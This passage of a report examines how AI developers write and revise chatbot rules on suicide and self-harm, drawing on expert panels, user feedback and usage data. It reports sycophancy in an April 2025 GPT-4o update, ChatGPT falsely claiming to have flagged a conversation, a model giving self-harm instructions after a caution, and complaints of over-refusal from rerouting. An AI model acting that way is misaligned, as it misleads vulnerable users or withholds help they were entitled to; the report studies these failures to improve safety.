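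The more concrete questions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. The clinicians' shared habits may explain some of it, because all six worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and they received feedback between batches.

High agreement also shows only that raters can apply a rubric consistently, not that its criteria are right. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with clinicians on criteria for replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Raters reached substantial agreement when applying them, but the researchers still listed using specialists as raters among their future improvements.

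### Settling on one rule

A chatbot can send only one reply at a time, so when experts disagree, the developer eventually has to choose between them. Bentley and colleagues took a majority vote of three clinicians. This is simple and works well for routine scoring, but it overruled one of the clinicians on about a quarter of the judgements. If two clinicians consider a reply exemplary and the third thinks it could seriously harm someone, the reply gets the top label. A developer who uses majority votes should at least have such splits reviewed again.

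Jafari and colleagues point out a different problem with averaging, which is that the average of several experts' scores may match nobody's clinical judgement. If Expert A scores a reply 4 on boundaries and Expert C scores it 2, a model trained towards 3 learns a standard that neither expert holds.

In adjudication, someone settles each disputed case. Lyu and colleagues' two clinicians agreed on whether a crisis resource was necessary for 80 of 94 messages (85 per cent), but the kappa was only 0.59. They agreed on every label for 41 messages. For 52 of the others, they followed a rule, fixed in advance, of deferring to the more experienced clinician. This rule is quick to apply, but the more experienced clinician can still be wrong. The researchers sensibly kept the other clinician's labels and repeated their analysis with them. No conclusion changed direction, but one figure moved by 9.8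 percentage points. Any developer could run this check with little effort.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can settle disputes about principle. Experts who talk until they agree may only be conforming to the group, and there may be no correct answer for them to find. Expert B said that no objective test can show whether a response is good.

Scoring each part of a reply separately can show where experts disagree. Judd and colleagues scored five things, and measured agreement on each: whether a reply named the risk, showed concern, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited them to keep talking. Clinicians might agree almost perfectly on whether a reply includes a phone number but hardly at all on its warmth, and a single overall score would hide this. The developer still has to decide how much each part matters.

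Another option is to keep the disagreement in the data. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, and reporting their scores by outlook. They also suggest treating wide disagreement as a reason for human review or for having the system behave more conservatively. But behaving more conservatively favours one side of the disagreement, because in practice it often means redirecting the user sooner, which Expert B thinks drives people away.

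How a developer should handle disagreement among experts probably depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree about whether a reply contains dangerous detail, clearer wording or a little discussion should settle it. If they disagree about whether a chatbot must keep reminding people that it is an AI, the developer should make the decision itself, record who disagreed and why, and publish the decision.

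### People missing from the panel

Clinicians mostly meet suicidal people as patients, and people who have been suicidal may want something else from a chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit posts and questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Most were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Their most common reason for using AI instead of talking to someone was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62 per cent), while 31 per cent said they couldn't afford professional help. A policy writer who thinks of chatbot users mainly as people without access to care would miss the wish not to burden others.

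The participants also ranked six possible responses to a user who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Overall, they preferred acknowledging what the person had said and then showing standard crisis resources. They were divided on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22 per cent ranked first and 25 per cent ranked last. Varadarajan and colleagues combined the rankings into a score from −3 to +3, where positive scores indicate a preference for resources or a handover over continued conversation. People with no suicidal ideation in the past year averaged +1.30, those with any ideation +0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk +0.07. The people at highest risk were therefore roughly indifferent on average, not opposed to crisis resources.

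These participants had all chosen to use AI for support, and their preferences aren't evidence of what keeps people safe. Nearly all those whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support approved of the suggestion, but it had no detectable association with contacting a professional. When the chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer, the odds that the person had contacted someone they trusted were about twice as high. The survey can't show that the suggestion caused the contact, but it gives developers good reason to test both kinds of referral, a comparison that clinicians might not have thought to make.

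Some developers and researchers do seek input from people with lived experience. Bentley and colleagues drew on their comments for a rubric, Anthropic's partner association includes them in its panel, and OpenAI plans to hear from teenagers and families. When announcing this work, neither company gave an example of a rule it had changed as a result. People with lived experience also disagree with one another, as they did over human handover, so a developer can't settle a question by consulting one or two of them.

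Another weakness is where the experts come from. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, recruited 12 clinicians, all based in the United States and licensed across 13 states. OpenAI's network looks much broader, but its announcement doesn't give the number of clinicians from each country or the languages they worked in. A helpline list like ThroughLine's solves only part of the problem, because someone also has to judge whether the words around the phone number suit the reader. Some researchers now start with experts outside the United States. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), practitioners from Singapore's frontline suicide-prevention and mental health services provided a clinical review.

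### Independence and influence

Developers choose their own advisers and sometimes pay them. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes a suicide benchmark that 50 licensed clinicians designed for Mpathic, a company that leading AI laboratories pay as a consultant. Payment is a reason for caution, but unpaid experts are not necessarily more independent, and few clinicians could rate hundreds of replies without pay. An open selection process helps somewhat. The *SAFE-Teen* researchers advertised publicly, received more than 100 applications and hired seven of their 12 clinicians after a paid trial. The other five came through existing collaborations.

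The public also tends to hear from advisers when they approve. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes new notifications to parents and includes a supportive statement from the founder of Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation that OpenAI had consulted about them. This is ordinary publicity, but readers can't learn from it what advice, if any, OpenAI turned down.

Advisers can't stop a product either. OpenAI wrote of its council, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." One fair argument for this is that a company that could blame its advisers would be harder to hold to account. OpenAI's plan for sexual content is a partial test of how much difference the advice makes.

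In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). OpenAI briefed its well-being council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks.

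After the Journal's report, an OpenAI spokesperson still described adult mode as forthcoming, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says it would cover only text. Then in late March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers among those whose objections led to the decision. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, citing the same newspaper report, says the decisive reasons were investors' criticism and internal resistance. OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the existing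 restrictions remained, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica.

The council got the result it wanted, but OpenAI carried on for about two months after hearing its objection and stopped only after investors and staff had also objected. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the council's advice influenced the decision. The public learned of the council's view from a newspaper, but OpenAI could fairly easily let the council publish its advice itself.

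## Learning from user feedback and usage data

Clinicians reviewed about 1,800 answers for OpenAI's October 2025 update, when about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Ordinary use also produces evidence about how well a policy works. Users rate replies, complain and answer surveys, and their conversations record what the chatbot did. But each kind of evidence tends to miss some of the people a suicide policy should protect.

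### What users tell the developer

The simplest signal is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. OpenAI adds up these ratings when it compares versions of a model, and has also used them directly in training. Ratings can therefore change how the chatbot behaves without anyone reading the conversation or changing the written rules. Anthropic trains Claude partly on people's feedback about how it should act. It also invites comments on sensitive conversations through the thumbs buttons or by email, and uses conversations that people share through its Feedback button as test material.

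Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the replies. Internal documents show the contractors training the chatbot to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

Written messages give more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, and can reveal a problem that nobody has thought to measure. In March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. Sam Altman forwarded them to senior colleagues, who began to look into the behaviour. A count of complaints would have missed these emails because they described wonderful conversations.

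A policy should forbid the chatbot to claim that it has made a report it can't make, and the product should give users a way to send reports that reach someone. In chats analysed by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told a distressed user that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

Relatives, teachers and clinicians can also refer cases, and they may know what happened after the conversation ended. One referral might lead staff to review an account, and several similar ones could justify a new rule. But staff need time to read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

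Developers also run preference comparisons, in which users choose between two replies or different groups of users get different versions. These are most useful for checking for side effects. In 2026 OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which give the model context about possible risk, and found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies written with and without them. This is decent evidence that the summaries don't make everyday replies much worse for ordinary users, but it doesn't show that they help anyone in danger.

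Surveys can reach people who never press a feedback button, and can cover life outside the chat. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more. The research helped draw OpenAI's attention to emotional reliance on the chatbot, which the company added to its standard safety tests in October 2025.

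General opinion polls are less useful for writing rules. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support, but many respondents may never have used one that way.

Panels of teenagers and parents can inform the rules for under-18s, parental controls and the wording of alerts. Consulting the two groups separately seems wise, since a teenager may not want to discuss private chats in front of a parent. Usage data can inform the same rules. OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use by October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

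### Why good ratings can hide harm

People in a suicidal crisis probably seldom rate a chatbot's replies. Those who do may well give a harmful reply a high rating, because a reply that agrees that life is hopeless can feel more understanding than one that gently disagrees. Someone who comes to serious harm after a conversation is also unlikely to go back and change a positive rating.

Averages would hide the problem even if everyone rated honestly. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version of a chatbot and 150 of them are in crisis. Approval rises from 80 to 82 per cent among the other 99,850 but collapses from 80 to 20 per cent among the 150. Overall approval is then

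(99,850 × 0.82 + 150 × 0.20) ÷ 100,000, or about 81.9 per cent.

The new version wins the comparison by nearly two points. To notice the damage, the developer would have to identify the 150 people and look at them separately.

OpenAI's update of April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a well-documented example of users' approval misleading a developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the result. For this update OpenAI added a signal that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that its changes, which had each looked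 beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.)

OpenAI then tried the new version on a small group of users. They liked it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were more likely to come back every day. Some of the staff who test each model by hand thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had been testing for it since 2022. The company put the users' preference ahead of the testers' concerns and finished the rollout on 25 April.

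The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Users complained almost immediately, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Within days, written complaints had exposed a fault that ratings had probably helped to create. But the complaints came from people who noticed the flattery and disliked it, and a user whose despair the chatbot had endorsed might have seen nothing to complain about.

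How much the ratings contributed to the problem is less certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced it to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its "early assessment", OpenAI also mentions changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and does not separate their effects. Withdrawing the update didn't fully solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from March, which Altman also publicly described as too sycophantic.

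OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the ratings are good. These are the right changes if OpenAI keeps to them. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a weaker remedy, because a person who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time.

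### Adults who objected to rerouting

Later that year, complaints pushed in the other direction. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive messages to a different model mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and made message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented it as a safeguard for "acute distress", while Turley's statement covered sensitive and emotional topics in general.

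Many paying adults were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model to suit their own tolerance for risk. On OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* asked for an opt-out, and another post complained that ChatGPT had become distant and therapeutic even in creative writing and light conversation. The Decoder reported that neurodivergent users and people under stress described overcautious reactions to neutral statements and said the chatbot lost track of conversations. Some of them had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and manage their days.

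These complaints are useful evidence of over-refusal. The last group's complaints deserve particular attention because a safety measure had apparently made things harder for people it might have been expected to help. But the complaints can't show how common the problem was. People the stricter model helped had little reason to post about it, and some critics mainly missed GPT-4o's warmth, which was part of what had worried OpenAI.

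OpenAI made the routing somewhat easier to see. Its help page, quoted in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), describes a note that sometimes appears under a reply when a different model wrote it. In October, OpenAI also began sending sensitive messages from its faster models to GPT-5 Instant instead of a slower reasoning model. It said it did this for speed, so it may not have been conceding to the critics.

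Altman responded more directly to complaints that the safer model was cold. In mid-October he said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let users choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky". OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to make the model warmer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley told staff that month that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that he linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

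None of these changes gave adults the opt-out they had asked for. By August 2026, GPT-4o was no longer available in the consumer app, according to Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing the share of messages it reroutes and how many of those showed no sign of distress on review.

### Counting conversations

Developers can use software to find problems in conversations that users haven't reported. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes one such tool, Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each, such as whether the assistant pushed back. The tool groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. Staff see the descriptions and totals but not the conversations. Anthropic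 says this kind of research can inform its guardrails. For example, if a cluster showed users asking how to support a suicidal friend, policy staff might notice that their rules cover only people who are themselves at risk.

If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault even in the good ones. Anthropic therefore recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Researchers can also miss a problem by not asking about it. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

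Once it did search, OpenAI published estimates. In October 2025 OpenAI put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15 per cent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* applied this to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people.

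OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. This estimate uses a broader definition and a different unit from the earlier one, so neither can be used to check the other.

Small errors in detection could substantially change the estimate of 1.2 million people because it represents such a small share of users. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of all users, 400,000 people, a third of the total, would be counted by mistake. Missed cases would make the figure too low, and the 0.15 per cent also leaves out people who only hint at their plans. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

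Definitions can matter even more. epocrates reports an analysis that applied one classifier, with two definitions of mental health use, to 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. When the definition required an identifiable real person seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21 per cent of conversations (about 1,300) qualified. When it included any mental health content, 4.90 per cent (about 30,400) did.

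By September 2026 more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the old rate that would mean at least 1.5 million people, but this estimate updates only the number of users, and both the chatbot and the people using it have changed since OpenAI measured the rate. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a newer survey of much broader use, in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other help with mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress.

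This uncertainty matters little when deciding whether suicide deserves a detailed policy, because even a third of OpenAI's estimate would be 400,000 people a week. It matters more when a developer uses live conversations to judge a change. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 safeguards and new model cut the rate of replies that fell short of its suicide and self-harm taxonomy by 65 per cent, but it gave no starting rate, and the result depends on which conversations its system found.

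### Consent and privacy

People often tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and many don't expect anyone to read them. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. OpenAI hides usernames from the contractors and tries to remove personal information, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Even without a name, the story of a crisis could identify someone to people who know them. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review conversations.

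Users give some consent when they choose a setting that lets a company use their conversations to improve its models, though they may have chosen it months before the conversation in question. Asking them again during a crisis would be intrusive. Analyzing only the conversations of people who opt in respects their choice, but it could distort the results if people with the most to hide opt out.

Deleting conversations quickly limits the damage from a leak, but a developer can't learn how someone fared over several months without keeping and linking their records. Anthropic draws a fresh random sample from a fixed period for each outside study. This makes people harder to identify, but it also means the studies can't show whether talking to Claude helped or harmed someone over time.

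Developers can share usage patterns with outside researchers without handing over the conversations. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran studies for groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, using about 250,000 conversations for each. The researchers chose the questions and were free to publish unwelcome findings, but they received only totals and descriptions of clusters of similar conversations. Anthropic had the final say on what data to share, and it redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters it reviewed, including descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results but could not.

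This protection makes research on suicide harder. Anthropic drops clusters that contain too few people, and plans to raise the minimum substantially. If one conversation in 2,000 concerned suicidal thoughts, a sample of 250,000 would contain only about 125. A small group of these, such as conversations with people who had hidden their injuries from a parent, could easily fall below the minimum and be dropped. Researchers could avoid this by first selecting relevant conversations from a much larger pool.

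OpenAI and Anthropic scanned chats from a set period and shared anonymised findings on mental health with Transluce, Axios reported. Transluce used the findings to make its simulated users more realistic. It has also published a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, for other researchers to examine.

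Some researchers still want to study the conversations themselves. Jared Moore, who had tested chatbots with invented prompts, told Tech Policy Press that he wanted to see how problems arise in real people's chats. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since built a test from the transcripts of people who reported psychological harm. Such transcripts show message by message how a conversation went wrong, which a cluster description can't. But because they come from people who reported harm, they can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs.

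## Writing the rules on suicide and self-harm

After gathering research, expert advice and user feedback, a developer has to turn them into rules. "Support people in distress" is a sound principle, but two people who accept it could disagree about whether a kind reply with no helpline number complies. OpenAI makes the same point about honesty, which it calls a good value "but not a complete decision procedure". It considers a rule usable if, when one person writes an answer to a realistic prompt, another should be able to tell whether the rule allows it, except perhaps at the margins.

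A rule about suicide has to work for classifiers and human reviewers as well as for the chatbot. "Respond warmly to anyone who is struggling" might be enough to guide the chatbot, but a classifier can't use it to distinguish a bad week at work from a suicidal crisis.

### The parts of a rule

A rule needs to define the signals in a conversation that trigger it. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives the example of a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy an everyday item that a suicidal person could misuse. The question would be harmless by itself, and the bad news would call only for sympathy, so the signal is the combination. OpenAI's example of a violation is a reply that sympathises and then names some shops.

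The rules need to grade warning signs by severity, or the chatbot will answer a passing wish to be dead in the same way as a plan to attempt suicide tonight. The grades should describe what the person has expressed, since nobody can reliably predict what they will do. OpenAI's public rule has one clear step up in severity, at which the assistant must always advise immediate help because the user is in imminent danger.

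A policy's description of the desired response should rule out replies that sound kind but don't help. OpenAI wants the assistant to acknowledge the person's feelings, but not to offer unrealistic reassurance, pretend to know what they are going through or recommend a specific treatment. In one of its sample violations, the assistant tells a suicidal user that there are many great things to live for, a reply that a well-meaning policy writer could easily have offered as the model answer.

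A policy also needs to spell out what content it forbids. OpenAI's ban on enabling self-harm clearly covers instructions, but a reviewer might not know whether it also covers comparing methods, helping someone hide injuries or correcting a mistake in a plan.

Exceptions can conflict with the self-harm ban. Suppose a content moderator asks ChatGPT to translate a post that contains instructions for self-harm. Under the October 2025 text, the model may transform restricted material that a user supplies, provided it adds nothing and fills no gaps. But that exception doesn't override policies outside the sections on restricted and sensitive content, and the self-harm ban is outside them. Careful readers could still disagree about whether to allow the translation, because the moderator already has the text. A worked example in the rules would settle whether it is allowed.

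OpenAI's examples usually show a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and OpenAI prefers prompts close to a boundary. An example in which someone asks outright for a method is less instructive than the one about the lost job, because the right answer is obvious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in its latest revision have obvious answers.

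### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's rule, which thezvi summarised, had the heading "Do not encourage self-harm". By October 2025 OpenAI had added delusions and mania to it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, introduced a replacement organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care.

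Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's rulebook and found the red lines and levels of authority essentially unchanged. But OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it explains the purpose of root rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

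Suicide brings two of the five values into conflict. Mowshowitz reads the new text as saying that OpenAI wants the model to warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it. That can't apply to someone who has decided to die, so the limit on self-harm has to be one of the firm limits. The new text also includes guidance on using past chats without reading too much into them. For example, a person who described a crisis in March and asks for a pasta recipe in June should probably just get the recipe.

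Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that Claude should respond with care and compassion while pointing people "towards human support where possible", such as a helpline, a professional, or a trusted friend or relative. Anthropic gives further guidance in the system prompt, a public set of instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. Other companies' apps don't include that prompt, so Anthropic has to rely mainly on training there.

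Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules are easier to check. An outsider can tell from a transcript whether a model followed OpenAI's instruction never to quit the conversation, but can't so easily measure compassion. A model that has learned only rules, though, may have little guidance when none of them applies. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it now wants its models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

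As of February 2026, Google's rule for Gemini was simpler. Once a prompt had a high probability of self-harm, Gemini was to give crisis resources and go no further. Software can apply such a threshold consistently, but the rule doesn't cover how to answer a message just below the threshold.

### An independent taxonomy of crises

Researchers outside these companies have drawn the categories differently. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, JMIR Mental Health, 2026) sorts messages into six kinds of crisis: self-harm, thoughts of suicide, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. A further label, "no crisis", covers everything else. The team, which included psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience, added risk-taking after noticing that their first list had no place for people who described dangerous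 behaviour. A developer thinking only about "suicide" and "self-harm" could also miss these people.

The mental health work that OpenAI announced in October 2025 covered suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The academic list has no category for psychosis or emotional reliance, but it includes anxiety crises and drug withdrawal, which OpenAI's announcement did not. A chatbot that followed the academic list might therefore give a person in withdrawal a carefully designed response, while one that followed OpenAI's categories might give an ordinary answer.

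Four experts used the academic taxonomy to label 206 messages. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 (a measure like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters). They disagreed mostly about whether a message showed a crisis. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" for the same message about half the time, and for risk-taking the figure was 36 per cent. They rarely confused the other categories with one another. This suggests a developer should choose many of its borderline examples from messages that might not show a crisis.

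The researchers gave the same instructions to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It agreed with the experts slightly more (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.65) than they agreed with each other (0.55). So people and software can apply the same written definitions about equally well, at least to short messages like these.

The taxonomy's main weakness as a working policy is that each message gets only one label. If someone in withdrawal also wants to die, the researchers' model judge grades the reply only against the criteria for whichever label was chosen. If that label is "substance abuse or withdrawal", the judge might approve a reply that never mentions suicide. A developer should allow several labels or decide which takes priority. It would also need to add severity levels, because the labels describe only the kind of crisis.

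### From refusal to answering the safe part

Under a simple refusal rule, the model either answers or declines a request as a whole. But someone writing about suicide may ask for a method and describe the debts that have made them desperate, and a flat refusal would also ignore the debts.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found many near-refusals from gpt-4o-mini, which often apologised, said it couldn't provide the help the person needed and suggested a professional. Their judge typically gave these replies 3 out of 5. GPT-5-nano, released in August 2025, scored higher. It more often welcomed the person's message and added regional helplines and basic grounding techniques. Both are small models that newer ones have overtaken, and the study can't show which change in training caused the improvement.

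Under safe completion, the alternative that OpenAI adopted, the model decides what its reply can safely include instead of whether to accept the request. For the person in debt, it would leave out any information about methods, say plainly that it won't help with that, and respond to the despair. It could then offer to talk about the debts or help find advice on them. It would also have to check that its answer, combined with earlier messages, didn't supply the information it had withheld.

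This approach can fail if the model gives a warning and then provides the forbidden detail. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, often gave instructions after a brief caution. In their study, 17.5 per cent of its replies to messages about self-harm received the lowest score. A rule should therefore state that a disclaimer never makes forbidden detail acceptable.

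Some requests have no part that a chatbot can safely answer. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants to know the volume of a bomb they intend to build. A chatbot violates the spec if it refuses to help with the bomb but then calculates the volume of a sphere of the same size. The equivalent for self-harm would be to decline a question about a method and then answer it as a neutral medical question.

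### The hard choices

Safe completion lets a chatbot withhold information while still talking to the person, but a developer has to decide how long the conversation should go on. Some reasons favor an early handover, because each further reply could contain a mistake and a person who keeps typing may put off calling someone who could come to their door. But the person may have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and may not call anyone after the chatbot stops. Staying seems better, provided the chatbot keeps encouraging contact with other people. OpenAI's October 2025 instruction was to default to inaction when two root rules conflicted. That works well for dangerous information but badly when a person is in danger, because silence may harm them.

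Developers also have to decide when the chatbot should give a helpline number. Giving it every time is easy and covers cases the model has misjudged. But repetition makes replies formulaic, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that boilerplate may discourage people from seeking help again. In its longer test conversations, Anthropic checks whether Claude offers resources "without being overbearing", which is a sensible aim but doesn't specify when to offer them. A more precise rule would be to give the number at the first clear sign of suicidal thoughts, and again if the danger grows or the person asks. If a banner already shows the number, the chatbot can focus its reply on what the person wrote.

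The rules need to limit what chatbots write in fiction, because anyone can call a request a story, and chatbots have failed tests that present requests this way. But banning the subject would exclude much serious literature and turn away people who write about their own despair. One workable test is to consider the passage without the story around it. If it would still tell readers how to kill or injure themselves, the chatbot shouldn't write it.

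Most research questions are easier, since statistics and prevention studies endanger nobody. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075 per cent of benign test requests, which included questions of this kind. Requests are harder to handle when someone says they need details of methods for their work. OpenAI's October 2025 text allowed no "good cause" exception for restricted content. This rule inconveniences genuine researchers, but they have professional sources, and the chatbot can't check who they are.

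Someone grieving may write "I can't go on without her" and mean only that they miss her terribly. A list of crisis numbers could then feel dismissive. But people bereaved by suicide are at higher risk themselves, so the chatbot shouldn't assume the phrase is only a figure of speech. It can respond to the loss first and then ask what the person meant.

A user who is worried about a friend needs practical help asking the friend about suicide and finding support. A rule that treats every mention of suicide as the user's own crisis would mishandle this case. Sometimes users say "my friend" when they mean themselves, but the chatbot doesn't have to work that out. It can help with the friend and then ask how the user is coping.

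Some people live with suicidal thoughts for years. If every mention brings the full crisis response, they may learn not to mention them. But having had these thoughts for years doesn't make a person safe, and a bad day may look much like any other from outside. Asking whether today feels different from usual respects what the person has said and gives them a chance to report a change.

The argument for harm reduction is that people who injure themselves without wanting to die may not be able to stop at once, and that untreated injuries get worse. The argument against it is that advice on self-injury done "more safely" may teach or normalise it. A rule can allow information on first aid, signs that an injury needs a doctor and ways to get through an urge, while forbidding any advice on technique. Some clinicians might go further with a patient they know well, but a chatbot doesn't know the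 person that well. OpenAI asks its models to take extra care with the whole subject when talking to teenagers.

Some jurisdictions allow terminally ill adults to request medical help to die. OpenAI's October 2025 self-harm rule contained no exception for this, so a cautious model might give a dying patient with a legal question only a crisis line. The chatbot could instead explain the law, discuss palliative care and help the person prepare to talk to a doctor, without describing anything they could do alone. A developer might reasonably worry that a depressed user could claim to be terminally ill, but the eligibility rules are public and require doctors to assess the person.

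### Drafting and revising a short rule

A first draft might read:

> If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, respond with empathy, give a crisis helpline and do not provide information about methods.

The problems with this reasonable-looking rule appear when two careful readers apply it to invented messages. Ana follows the exact wording, while Ben follows what he takes to be the rule's purpose.

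| Message | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to kill myself tonight." | Gives a helpline | Gives a helpline and urges the user to call emergency services |
| "I keep wishing I wouldn't wake up." | Sees no thought of suicide, so doesn't apply the rule | Gives a helpline |
| "I've thought about suicide most days for ten years. Today's no worse. Can we just talk?" | Gives a helpline | Talks, without giving a number |
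| "My friend says everyone would be better off without her. What do I say?" | Doesn't apply the rule | Helps the user talk to the friend |
| "Daniel takes his own life in my last chapter. Make it feel real." | Writes the scene with no limits | Writes the scene without the method |
| "I need someone to take my dog for good, by Friday." | Helps find a new home | Gives a helpline |

The most dangerous fault is grammatical. The ban on methods depends on the "if" at the start, so Ana has no reason to keep a method out of Daniel's chapter. The draft also has no grades of severity, doesn't define "suicidal thoughts" and covers only the user's own risk. A revision could fix these problems:

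> 1. Never describe or compare methods of suicide or self-harm, whoever asks and for whatever purpose, including fiction.
> 2. If the user intends to act soon, urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line now, and stay in the conversation.
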